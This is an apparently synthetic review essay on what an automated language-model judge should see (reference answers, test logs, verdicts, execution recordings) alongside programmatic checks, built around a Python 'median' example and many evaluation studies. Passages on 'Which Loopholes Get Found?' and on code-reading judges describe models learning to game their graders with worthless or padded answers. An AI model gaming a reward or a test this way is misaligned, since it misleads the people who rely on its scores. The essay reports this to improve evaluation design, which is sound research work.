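# Should a language-model judge see reference answers and test results when a program already checks correctness?

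## What the program checks, what the judge rates, and what the judge can be shown

Developers of language models need grades for far more answers than people could read, so they automate the grading, mostly in two ways. The first is a programmatic check, a program that tests an answer and returns a pass or fail, called the verdict. It may run code against unit tests (small programs that call the code on known inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones), compare a final number with the correct one, or apply static analysis, which inspects code for faults without running it. The second is a judge, another language model prompted to rate the answer.

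Programs and judges have different weaknesses. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing models that work with tools over many steps, describes code-based graders as fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when a valid answer departs from the expected pattern. Model-based graders are flexible, but they vary from run to run and need calibration against human experts. According to Anthropic, coding evaluations typically use unit tests for correctness and a judge for overall code quality. Each answer then gets two grades, and someone has to decide how much of the program's findings to show the judge.

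### Judges and rubrics

A judge can score one answer at a time, often out of ten (single-answer grading), or read two answers and pick the better one or declare a tie (pairwise comparison). *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes both formats and their drawbacks. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems compared, while single scores can miss small differences and may drift when the judge model changes. The paper's main judge, GPT-4, agreed with human experts on 85% of the votes that were not ties, while two humans agreed with each other on 81%.

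You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the arrangement as a function:

ŷ = J(x, C)

Here x is the thing to judge, C is the context that comes with it (a rubric, a reference answer, part of a log), and ŷ is the resulting score or preference. Apart from what it learned in training, an ordinary judge has only x and C to go on, so the dispute over what to show a judge is about what C should include.

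Most judges work from a rubric, which *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output. The idea comes from educational measurement. A holistic rubric has one overall score, an analytic rubric has a separate score for each dimension, such as naming or structure, and an atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no questions, such as whether every function has a docstring. A program could settle some of these items. Qualitative criteria are the ones that no program settles, such as clarity, style, soundness of reasoning and how easily another programmer could maintain the code.

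### A running example

Suppose the task is to write a Python function `median(values)` that returns the median of a list of numbers, returns `None` for an empty list, and leaves the caller's list unchanged. Four of the five unit tests cover a list of odd length, a list of even length, a single number and an empty list. The fifth calls the function on [3, 1, 2] and checks that the list is still [3, 1, 2] afterwards.

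Answer A passes all five:

```python
def median(values):
    l = []
    for i in range(len(values)):
        l.append(values[i])
    for i in range(len(l)):
        for j in range(len(l) - 1):
            if l[j] > l[j + 1]:
                t = l[j]
                l[j] = l[j + 1]
                l[j + 1] = t
    if len(l) == 0:
        return None
    if len(l) % 2 == 1:
        return l[int((len(l) - 1) / 2)]
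    else:
        return (l[int(len(l) / 2) - 1] + l[int(len(l) / 2)]) / 2
```

It copies the list element by element and then sorts it by hand, in a language that does both in one call, and names like `l` and `t` tell a reader nothing. Answer B is much more pleasant to read:

```python
def median(values):
    """Return the median of values, or None if the list is empty."""
    if not values:
        return None
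    values.sort()
    middle = len(values) // 2
    if len(values) % 2 == 1:
        return values[middle]
    return (values[middle - 1] + values[middle]) / 2
```

B fails the fifth test because `values.sort()` reorders the caller's list. Replacing that line with `ordered = sorted(values)` and then using `ordered` would fix this.

An evaluator who wants one number per answer has to combine the two grades into a hybrid score. OpenAI's *Graders*, the manual for a service that OpenAI is now retiring, describes a common method in which the developer names several graders and writes a formula over their results. For `median`, the formula might be 0.7 × tests + 0.3 × readability, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the judge rates A's readability at 3 out of 10 and B's at 9. If "tests" means the share of tests passed, A scores 0.79 and B scores 0.83. If it means the all-or-nothing verdict,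 B drops to 0.27. Other rules are stricter. Anthropic mentions requiring every grader to pass. *Cowork-Gym* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which generates practice workplace tasks for agents, combines program and judge scores using normalised weights but caps the total when an agent breaks a "red-line constraint".

A hybrid score can be used to rank answers or as a reward in reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Grading errors do more harm in training than in ranking. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) explains that a wrong solution that passes the tests reinforces the wrong behaviour, a correct one that fails is penalised, and a model that keeps improving learns to exploit any remaining gap between the grade and what people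 wanted.

### Five levels of disclosure

Beyond its instructions and rubric, the judge's prompt can hold more or less about the answer. For answer B the levels look like this:

| Level | What the prompt contains | What the judge can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Task and answer only | The task statement and B's code | Whatever it finds by reading. It may or may not notice that `values.sort()` alters the caller's list |
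| Reference answer | Also a correct `median`, built on `ordered = sorted(values)` | That B departs from a good solution at the sorting step, if it compares them closely |
| Program output | Also the test log: four passes, then a failure with "expected [3, 1, 2], found [1, 2, 3]" | What went wrong, on which input, and by implication the verdict |
| Verdict | Also the line "Tests: FAIL" | That B has some fault, with no hint of where it lies or how serious it is |
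| Another grader's score | Also the line "Reviewer 1, readability: 4/10" | What somebody else thought, though not necessarily why |

A pipeline can combine these, and it can show the judge the program's verdict without a reference answer. A judge is blind if it sees only the task and the answer it is rating, and informed if it sees anything more. The possible additions are so different that "informed" means little unless the reader knows which ones the judge saw.

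The table is not ordered by increasing information. A full test log nearly always reveals the verdict, but almost none of the log can be inferred from the verdict alone. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) illustrates how the extra detail can help, though it feeds the output to a reward formula and involves no judge. A formal verifier tries to prove that a program meets its specification on all inputs, and the reward is the weighted fraction of the proof's obligations that the program satisfies. Models trained on that reward did better than models trained on pass or fail under otherwise identical settings.

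A reference answer has a peculiarity of its own: the text is the same whether the judge is reading A or B. Output, verdicts and other graders' scores concern one answer in particular, and can dispose the judge for or against it before it reads a line of code. (A reference may still play favourites. The one in the table looks a great deal like B and hardly at all like A, which is the correct answer of the two.)

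Current systems differ widely in what they show the judge. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, the judge receives the task, a reference solution and the candidate's solution, and scores ten dimensions that range from the correctness of the result to organisation and terminology. The same reference informs all ten ratings, though several have little to do with correctness. In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026), the judges receive a failing test's code, error message and execution trace, and use them to decide whether a code change has introduced an unexpected bug. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) describes a coding contest that leaves the ground-truth labels out of every request to the judges.

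*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) gave its judges nearly everything: the task, the record of the agent's work, the agent's code, a reference implementation and the evaluation results. An adjudicator also saw the labels that three judges had already assigned. But the aim was to diagnose why agents had submitted wrong code after checking it themselves, and all 249 cases had failed. Because the verdict was the same for every case, it could not bias a judge toward any one of them, so the study provides little evidence about the danger of showing verdicts when some answers pass.

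### Three purposes of a judge

What a judge should see depends on what it is for, and at least three purposes go by the same name.

Some judges decide correctness because no program can, as with a legal opinion. Even for a number, a rigid comparison can reject a good answer. Anthropic reports that the grader for one benchmark, CORE-Bench, marked down 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…. In this role the judge replaces the program, so there is no program's verdict to show it, and the remaining question is whether to give it a reference answer.

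Other judges rate qualities that no program measures. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a literature review, sorts the criteria for judging generated code into functionality and quality, with readability and adherence to best practices under quality. For `median`, the tests cover functionality, and the judge is there to recognize that B is more readable than A. The example does not settle whether the judge should also see the result of the fifth test, and such cases are common in real code. One could argue that it shouldn't, because the program has already recorded that failure, or that it should, because silently rearranging a caller's data is a bad practice the judge is supposed to rate, and the test log is the surest way to show the judge that it happened.

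The third purpose is to catch the program's mistakes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems from a 500-problem set of real software repairs. Engineers found material flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them. The sample consisted of problems that one of OpenAI's models did not solve consistently, so the rate for the whole set is presumably lower. In 35.5% of the sample, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the problem description did not specify. If the `median` task had never mentioned the caller's list, the fifth test would have this flaw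 and B's failure would be the test author's fault. A judge could see this from the test log but not from the word "FAIL" alone, which would wrongly suggest that B was at fault.

The Qwen Team built a judge for this third job. It explores the software project, reads the tests, and decides whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. The team scored its decisions against human labels by F1, which combines precision and recall. Also showing the judge the correct repair slightly raised F1 on whether the tests match the instructions, from 78.7 to 81.2, but slightly lowered it on whether the instructions are clear, from 92.3 to 90.8. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) instead trains a code judge by reinforcement learning, with an extra 0.10 of reward when the judge overturns an "Accepted" from the official tests by giving a valid counterexample, an input on which the code demonstrably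 goes wrong.

### Reference-guided grading in MT-Bench

In the same 2023 paper, Zheng and colleagues ran an early and influential test of giving a judge a reference answer. They used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, some of them in mathematics, and found that GPT-4 misgraded sums it could do itself. One question asks for the cost of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. GPT-4 correctly answered $280 when asked directly, but when asked to compare two answers, $115 and $295, it set out the sum 100 + 90 + 90, gave the total as 295, and judged the second answer correct.

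The researchers had GPT-4 compare two models' answers to ten maths questions, judging each pair in both orders, for a total of 20 judgments. They counted a failure whenever GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct. With the default prompt, it failed 14 times. Telling it to solve the problem itself before grading cut that to 6, though it often repeated the candidates' mistakes in its own working. It failed 3 times when it first solved the problem in a separate call, without seeing the candidates' answers, and then received its own solution as the reference.

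GPT-4 could already produce everything in that reference. But the candidates' answers could no longer influence the solution, so the result supports protecting a judge's reasoning from outside influence at least as much as it supports giving the judge more information. *No Free Labels* (2025) later described these references as unfiltered model output that was not guaranteed to be right. The counts are also tiny, and the prompts differ in more than the reference. The default prompt asks about helpfulness, relevance, depth and creativity, among other things, while both alternatives ask about correctness and helpfulness. The fairer comparison is therefore between the two alternatives, with 6 errors against 3. The experiment also counted only errors about correctness, so it doesn't show how a reference affects a rating of style.

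### Better-informed judgment or two separate measurements

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports experiments on seven benchmarks that varied only what the judge saw. Across three judges whose prices differed 10- to 17-fold, the material in the prompt mattered more than the choice of judge. A reference helped on questions with a single right answer, but on news summaries, placing a correct reference summary beside the source article undid most of the benefit of showing the article.

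The argument for disclosure is that a judge with more information judges better. The argument against it is that the two grades are meant to measure different things. If the judge's style rating partly repeats the test result, whether through a halo effect (an impression of one quality spreading to ratings of others) or through anchoring on a number it has just read, the second grade adds less information than it appears to. A small change in the rating can reverse the ranking of the `median` answers. Suppose the judge learns that B failed and lowers its readability rating from 9 to 6. B's code hasn't changed, and the formula already lowers its score for the failed test, yet its hybrid score falls from 0.83 to 0.74, below A's 0.79. The lower rating might reflect a real defect that the judge now sees in how B treats its caller's data, or it might count the same failure twice, and readers can't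 tell which from the score alone.

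## The case for giving the judge a reference answer

A judge that has no reference answer and cannot produce the correct answer itself can only grade a response on how plausible it looks. Confident wording and steps that appear to follow from one another make a response look plausible, but a capable model's wrong answers have these too. People who favour references therefore expect a judge without one to do worst on questions it could not have answered itself, and to err mostly by accepting wrong answers. The evidence for the first expectation is strong, and the evidence for the second is reasonably good.

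### Questions the judge cannot answer

The most direct test is in *No Free Labels*, by researchers at Kensho Technologies and MIT. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions, each with a full worked answer. Writing and checking each question and its answer took about an hour. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and collected 1,200 answers from six language models. Human experts marked every answer three times, counting an answer as wrong if any part of it was wrong. The researchers then dropped the 14% of cases on which the experts reached no clear consensus.

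Five of the six models also served as judges, with instructions to grade correctness only. Since each judge had answered the same questions itself, the researchers knew which ones it could answer. They gave it no reference, its own answer as the reference, or a human-written correct answer, and measured its agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which judge and experts agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. These are the results for GPT-4o, the model that did best on the finance questions:

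| Task, and whether GPT-4o had answered the question correctly | No reference | Its own answer | Human-written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the correct one of two answers; it had | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Pick the correct one of two answers; it had not | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Mark a single answer; it had | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Mark a single answer; it had not | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

(Kappa also depends on how evenly right and wrong answers are mixed, so it is safer to read along the rows than to compare the last two with each other.)

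GPT-4o judged poorly without a reference answer on questions it had got wrong, even when exactly one of the two answers was correct. Phi-4, a smaller model, did no better than chance on such pairs without a reference (−0.08) and reached 0.75 with a human-written one. GPT-4o's own answers helped it only when they were right. In the MT-Bench experiment, GPT-4 graded better after solving each problem separately, but those problems were mostly sums it could do. The same limit presumably applies to commit-first judging, where the judge records its own answer before it uses the candidate's.

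A good reference can also make up for a weaker judge. With human-written references, Qwen 2.5 7B, a model small enough to run on a single graphics card, marked single answers with a κ of 0.54 on questions it could answer and 0.56 on those it couldn't. GPT-4o, using its own answers as references, scored 0.52 and 0.13. The two models could answer different questions, so the splits do not match exactly. In pairwise comparison, GPT-4o did better than Qwen on the questions it could answer and much worse on the rest.

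A reference seems to be useful mainly because it is correct. The researchers compared several kinds of reference across all five judges, using the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Agreement (κ) was 0.69 with human-written answers and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers, which humans had confirmed as correct. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.50 with an answer to an unrelated question. When the researchers edited the human answers to reach a wrong conclusion but otherwise look much the same, agreement fell to 0.21 because the judges rejected correct answers. Occasionally a judge detected the error and overruled the reference. The researchers advise having a person at least check each reference, even if a model writes it. They found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4 references supplied with the MT-Bench questions were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

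References can mislead in other ways, particularly on open-ended tasks. *RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that fixed references helped judges rate translations but hurt their ratings of stories. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that scores are unreliable when the reference contradicts what the judge model learned in training.

The benefit of references reported in *No Free Labels* may be slightly larger than it would be elsewhere, for two reasons. First, the human experts saw the same reference as the judge, so an error in it would have biased both in the same direction and counted as agreement. This probably matters little here, because the questions had unambiguous answers and the references went through several checks, but it would matter a good deal for essays. Second, the judges all date from 2024, and current models could answer many of the questions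 those judges got wrong. By the paper's logic, a judge that can answer more questions needs a reference less often. The benefit would then shift to harder questions, which evaluators of new models most want to ask.

### Wrong answers that the judge accepts

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested the second expectation in three languages. They first ran calibration experiments to measure the judge models' knowledge of the task, then added a reference answer to the prompt, varying its position. Without the reference, the judges tended to give credit to incorrect answers. Adding it reversed up to 85% of their correct-or-incorrect decisions in some settings. Where human annotations were available, the changes generally agreed with them.

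The 85% is the top of a range, so it describes the worst settings, not a typical judge. If most of those reversals were right, the judge had been wrong about most of the answers in those settings. This is a good reason to follow Kranti and Vajjala's recommendation to first grade a sample both with and without references, and to use the judge without them only if the two sets of grades are close.

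*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) also supports giving the judge a reference answer. The researchers took exam questions from two difficult multiple-choice sets, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, and removed the answer options. When DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini graded the replies without the correct answer, more than 80% of their errors came from accepting a reply that humans had marked wrong. Given the correct answer, even Qwen3-4B, a very small model, graded at close to human level. However, even a judge with no bias towards leniency could make mostly errors of this kind if most replies were wrong, because it would have more chances to accept a wrong reply than to reject a right one.

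Judges in *No Free Labels* also wrongly accepted their own answers more often than other models' answers, especially when they had no reference or one they had written themselves. A human-written reference reduced both kinds of error and narrowed the gap. This matters for any training method in which a model grades its own work.

Some recent benchmarks give the judge a reference answer for work that no program can check. *GPBam* (2026), which consists of German public law exams, gives three judges the case, a reference solution and the essay, and takes the median of their scores. It also submits three control answers for each case: the reference solution, the reference solution to a different case, and a text that only repeats the facts. These show how the judges score a perfect answer and two worthless ones. *L2-Bench* (2026), on second-language teaching, also gives its production judge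 an expert's answer, and instructs the judge to treat it as a guide and remember that there are valid alternatives.

### Training with a reference in place of a checker

Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the result. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a judge given a reference answer could take the place of a checker in general instruction following, where no program can determine which of two answers is better.

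The researchers first tested how well eleven open models judged pairs of answers from five datasets with human preferences. GPT-4o supplied the references. With the researchers' own prompts, the judges picked the humans' choice 73.7% of the time without a reference and 79.1% with one. Much of the gain depended on telling the judge what to do with the reference. Two older prompts gained only about two points when a reference was added (72.3% to 74.0%, and 72.5% to 74.8%). The new prompt tells the judge to check facts against the reference, consider how closely each answer matches it, and discourage content that goes beyond it.

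Weak judges gained the most from seeing a reference answer. Mistral 7B rose from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama 3.1 70B barely changed, from 85.6% to 85.9%, and Qwen 2.5 14B fell by about a point. The judges also agreed with one another in 81.4% of cases, up from 76.6%. Higher agreement is good if the judges agree because they are right, but eleven judges that rely on the same reference will also share its mistakes.

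There is less evidence that references help stronger judges. On a set of 319 deliberately misleading pairs, GPT-4o's accuracy was 85.4% without a reference, 86.8% with references it had written itself, and 88.4% after a researcher had improved some of those references by hand. The researcher didn't see the candidate answers while editing, which is good practice. But the edits covered only 23 pairs, which the team had chosen because GPT-4o had judged them wrongly, so the edits could raise GPT-4o's accuracy but not lower it.

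In the first stage of the training experiment, Shi and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Qwen2.5-7B, to imitate DeepSeek-V3's answers to 60,000 instructions. Generating those answers cost about $40, much less than paying a financial professional for an hour per question. In the second stage, each model wrote five new answers to every instruction and judged all ten pairs itself, with DeepSeek's answer as the reference. Shi and colleagues then trained the model on the best and worst of the five using direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. The control differed only in that the model judged without the reference.

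The researchers scored the results on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks on which a strong model compares each answer with one by GPT-4:

| Training of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the references only | 53.9 | 42.2 |
| Then self-judging without references | 67.5 | 53.8 |
| Then self-judging with references | 73.1 | 58.7 |
| Then a separately trained reward model as judge | 73.9 | 58.6 |

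For Qwen, the reference added 4.9 points on AlpacaEval and 2.3 on Arena-Hard. A small model with access to references supervised its own training about as well as a dedicated reward model did, without new preference labels. This is the best evidence that references are useful in training as well as in evaluation.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from the reference itself. In all four comparisons, self-judging without a reference had already produced at least 70% of the improvement over imitation. The benchmarks also rely on language-model judges, which give DeepSeek-V3 high scores (84.8 and 94.9). Training a model to prefer answers like DeepSeek's would raise its score even if human readers saw no difference. The effect also wasn't strongest on tasks where checkers are unavailable. When the researchers divided the benchmark instructions by type, references substantially improved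 both models on coding and maths. On creative tasks, Llama still gained considerably, but Qwen gained less.

### Turning the reference into a rubric

An evaluator can use a reference answer without showing it to the judge. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of rewarding a model in medicine and science, where an answer may be right in some respects and poor in others. They trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, sampling 16 responses to each question, and used GPT-4o mini as the judge.

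The simplest reward, Direct-Likert, is a rating from 1 to 10 that the judge gives after reading the question and the response. For Reference-Likert, the judge also reads a reference answer and rates the response by comparison with it. For the rubric rewards, another model first writes a list of 7 to 20 criteria for that particular question, labelled as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The judge can then check each criterion separately, and a formula combines the results:

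r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

where c_j is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and w_j is the criterion's weight. Alternatively, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10. This second version did better overall, and it is the one in the comparison below. The scores come from 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with marking criteria written by physicians.

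| Reward used in training | What the judge reads besides question and response | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Likert | Nothing | 23.9% |
| Reference-Likert | The reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference | The rubric | 32.0% |
| Rubric written from a reference | The rubric | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by humans | The rubric | 34.8% |

Including a reference with the plain rating added 7.8 points, and letting the rubric's writer see one added another 3.9. Both results favour references. The middle row complicates the case, however, because a rubric written without a reference did as well as the plain rating with one. A judge using a plain 1-to-10 scale may be hindered as much by not knowing what to look for as by not knowing the answer.

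The smaller differences should carry little weight. Rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without references scored 34.2%, within two points of the reference-based rubrics. In a separate experiment, rubrics that the original writer, o3-mini, made from references scored 37.2%. HealthBench also marks answers against rubrics, which suits a model trained on rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that testing on the same kind of material enlarges the gains. In their main experiments, with about 20,000 training prompts in each field, the rubric reward had only a small advantage over Reference-Likert.

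The prompts in the paper's appendix show that the rubric judge never received the reference, but the rubric often contained the reference's answer. In a medical question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours, the reference recommends about 150 mEq (milliequivalents, a measure of dose), and an essential criterion in the rubric requires the response to recommend "about 150 mEq". Another criterion includes the multiplication that gives the full dose of 780 mEq. In a chemistry example, the one-sentence reference states that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene, and the first criterion repeats it.

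Unlike a complete reference, a rubric lets an evaluator choose which details of the correct solution to show the judge. For the `median` task, a rubric drawn from the correct solution might include "leaves the caller's list unchanged", which would point the judge to B's bug, and "uses the language's built-in sort", which would count against A. An evaluator who wanted the judge to rate only readability could delete the first item and keep the second. Gunjal and colleagues had no reason to separate correctness items from quality items because their judge assessed both together.

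### When a program already has the answer key

Most of this evidence concerns correctness, which a program already checks in many pipelines. If an exact-match check compares the final number with the key, giving the judge the same key will make its correctness grades more accurate but add no new information. The rise in κ from 0.16 to 0.81 would then mean only that the judge had become better at reproducing a result the pipeline already had.

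Exact match can fail a sound answer, as it did with CORE-Bench's 96.12, whereas small judges with references graded free-form replies almost as well as humans in the answer-matching experiments. A worked reference also includes the reasoning behind the final answer. Some of the faulty MT-Bench references had the right final answer but invalid reasoning, and a program that checks only final answers would pass such work. The experts in *No Free Labels* marked an answer wrong for an error anywhere in it, so some of the judges' improvement may well be in assessing reasoning that exact match would have missed.

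Nobody has measured how large that part is in the studies described here. Researchers could do so by testing whether a reference still brings the judge closer to experts' opinions of the reasoning or style when every answer passes the programmatic check. Until someone does, the objection is strongest for tasks like `median`, where the five tests already reveal everything that a correct solution would show about B's failure. The solution might still show the judge how short and plain the function could be, but a gain in measuring correctness is not evidence of that benefit.

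### Exploiting a judge that holds the answer

A judge with the correct answer in its prompt isn't necessarily safe to train against, as Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) show in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. They trained a small model on maths problems, and its only reward came from a judge that compared its answers with the reference. A program that the model had no access to also checked the answers, so the researchers could tell when the judge rewarded wrong ones.

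Before training, the researchers measured how often each judge accepted different kinds of worthless answer that contained no mathematical work, and how often the untrained model produced each kind. They multiplied the two rates to estimate how often the model would find a flaw in the judge and be rewarded for it. In 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges between them, the model learned to exploit the judge. In all 12, it first exploited the flaw with the highest product. The judges' acceptance rates alone identified the right flaw in only six.

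The model exploited the judge only on hard problems. The training method compares each answer with others to the same problem. When the model rarely solves a problem, a worthless answer that the judge accepts may be the only one in its group to receive any reward, so training reinforces it strongly. These are also the problems on which the judge most needs a reference answer.

The experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't estimate how often it would. The untrained model hardly ever produced such answers on its own, so Lyu and colleagues deliberately added examples to its earlier training data. In three control runs without those examples, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. One of the judges accepted almost none of the worthless answers, and no model exploited it. The choice of judge therefore matters, but ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to it. Of two closely related judges,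 the more accurate one was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, and the other in one of three. The hidden program marked every exploit wrong, so a pipeline that left correctness to the program would have given the exploits no credit for correctness.

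## The case for giving the judge test results and program output

A reference answer shows the judge what a good solution looks like, but not what the candidate's code does when it runs. People who favour showing program output argue that neither people nor models can reliably work that out by reading the code, so a judge without the output rates how the code looks. This also affects judgments about qualities other than correctness, such as whether a web page is pleasant to use or a game responds promptly to the keyboard, because these qualities show only when someone runs the program.

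Suppose a web page uses answer B, the tidy `median` function that reorders its caller's list, to find the median of numbers people type in. The page might then reorder the user's numbers whenever it displays the median. Users would notice at once, but a judge reading the source would have to trace the list from the form to the function and back to the screen to find the bug.

### Human votes on programs that people had run

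*BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest public test of this argument with many kinds of code. BigCodeArena is a website where a visitor asks for a program and two anonymous models each write one. The site runs both programs and displays the results at the same time, so a faster model gains no advantage. Visitors can try out the programs and edit the code before voting for one of them, a tie or "both bad". The researchers collected more than 14,000 conversations and kept the 4,731 votes from those that had at least two turns and whose code had run.

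They then built BigCodeReward, a benchmark that measures how often a judge agrees with those votes. Fifteen models compared each pair of answers twice, first from the code alone and then with the execution results, which could include text logs, error messages and screenshots. They had three options, because the benchmark counts "both bad" as a tie. Thirteen of the fifteen agreed with people more often when they had the results. The table gives the percentage of votes that three of the judges matched, without and with execution results:

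| Type of task | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | InternVL3-78B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 54.6 → 63.8 | 56.7 → 62.3 | 57.3 → 46.8 |
| Diagrams | 55.7 → 69.8 | 55.0 → 71.8 | 49.7 → 39.2 |
| Problem solving | 43.8 → 57.5 | 52.0 → 57.9 | 50.7 → 54.5 |
| Scientific computing | 53.3 → 63.0 | 52.7 → 59.9 | 54.8 → 46.6 |
| Games | 57.3 → 65.4 | 58.1 → 66.2 | 60.0 → 47.0 |
| Web design | 57.7 → 65.0 | 59.1 → 62.4 | 60.0 → 42.9 |
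| Creative coding | 67.1 → 72.1 | 64.5 → 67.4 | 65.5 → 45.0 |

Diagrams gained the most, as one would expect, since a diagram's layout is hard to picture from its code. They made up only about 3% of the prompts, or roughly 150 votes. Zhuo and colleagues describe the gains in problem solving as smaller, but their figures don't support this. Excluding the two InternVL models, the average gain was 13.7 points for diagrams, 6.8 for problem solving, 5.4 for games and 3.4 for web design. The output of an algorithm is presumably mostly text and mainly shows whether the answer is right, so much of the benefit may have come from better judgments of correctness.

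Both InternVL models did worse overall when given the execution results, though they improved on problem solving. They probably struggled with the screenshots rather than with execution results in general. Either way, an evaluator can't assume that a judge will use extra evidence well just because it is relevant.

BigCodeReward measures a judge's agreement with people's overall preference, and people prefer programs that work. In one recorded session, a user first checked that an event planner would accept a test event, then complained that the interface was boring and asked for brighter colours. A vote at the end of such a session reflects both concerns. The judges' prompt also lists complete and accurate implementation of the requested features as the most important factor. A judge that became better at spotting broken programs would therefore score higher even if its opinion of their design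 stayed the same.

The voters had also seen the output, so the judges without it were trying to predict decisions based on evidence they lacked. Comparing judges with voters is reasonable if the aim is to predict what users will want, but it made a gain from showing the output likely in advance. Zhuo and colleagues also told only the judges without output to focus "purely on code quality, structure, and theoretical correctness", which the voters had no reason to do, and some of the gap may come from that instruction.

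Even with program output, the judges agreed with the original votes less often than experienced programmers did. Two programmers reran the code for 470 of the comparisons and agreed with the votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time. The best judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, agreed 66.2% of the time on the full set.

### Clicking through the program

BigCodeReward's screenshots capture only the opening view of a program. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) had a model click and type through 30 actions in each program and gave the judge a recording. On 6,858 pairs of web applications, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with human votes 65.6% of the time from code alone, 67.6% with a screenshot and 69.1% with the recording. For a second judge, GPT 5.6 Luna, agreement did not differ significantly between the three. The researchers suspect that this model is tuned for reading code and makes poor use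 of pictures.

These gains are smaller than most of those in BigCodeReward. Chi and colleagues used newer judges and data without ties, so the figures are not directly comparable. But they also removed every pair in which an application had failed to build. If much of the value of output comes from exposing programs that don't work at all, it should help less once those pairs are gone.

The recordings also helped with explicit requirements. Judges decided whether features in a set of games, such as standing on a platform, worked. Accuracy rose from 77.0% for an agent that could inspect only the code to 81.6% with interaction. Of the 412 requirements, 323 were broken, so a judge that called everything broken would have scored 78% if accuracy counts each requirement equally.

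The case is stronger in training, where a model can learn to write code that scores well with a judge that only reads it. According to *The Verification Horizon*, models can raise their scores from judges that inspect source code by writing more of it, and this works less well on a judge that operates the page in a browser. Chi and colleagues found something similar when they trained a model with rewards based only on recordings of the program in use. Compared with training on a code-only reward, this produced code that was 35.7% shorter and of about the same quality, and it lowered the build failure rate by 7.2 percentage points.

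Several benchmarks for web applications now require the judge to use evidence from running the application. *Cookie-Bench* (2026) has its judge give provisional scores from a static view and revise them after using the site, because broken forms and hidden steps appear only in response to input. *WebCraftBench* (2026) has its judge rate usability from observed behaviour and does not allow it to conclude from a still image that a moving part is broken.

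A recording helps only if it includes the behaviour in question. The automatic evaluator in *EvoWeb* (2026) gave each case one of three scores. It agreed with human annotators on 95.0% of the 261 cases that people could judge from screenshots, but on only 38.5% of the 39 cases where people had to open the application.

Evidence from a running program can also make a qualitative rating overlap with the tests. In *FronTalk* (2026), an agent plays a first-time visitor and a judge rates usability based on what happens. For weaker models, usability depended mostly on basic functions, such as whether the navigation links worked. A user would surely agree with that judgment, but the model may already have lost marks for the same links in the tests.

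### Programs that cannot run

A judge that only reads an answer can miss faults that a program would detect almost instantly. In November 2026, Fetanat repeated an earlier evaluation on 421 Python problems, using a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and two versions of it with further training (*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, 2026). In the first run, less than 1% of each model's answers were invalid Python. In the second, for unknown reasons, the two trained versions produced invalid code in 63% and 67% of their answers, usually because of an extra closing bracket.

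The judge was a larger model, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, which received the problem, the reference solution and the answer, and replied with a single character for correct or incorrect. From the version trained on a judge's ratings, it accepted 60.56% of the answers that Python could not parse, compared with 83.35% of those it could. The table shows the estimated chance that at least one answer to a problem succeeds, according to the judge and according to the tests:

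| Model | Answers that parse | One attempt: judge / tests | 128 attempts: judge / tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.60% | 84.12% / 33.74% | 97.15% / 44.18% |
| Trained on test results | 36.96% | 67.45% / 12.39% | 95.25% / 30.17% |
| Trained on a judge's ratings | 33.10% | 68.10% / 11.42% | 96.44% / 28.27% |

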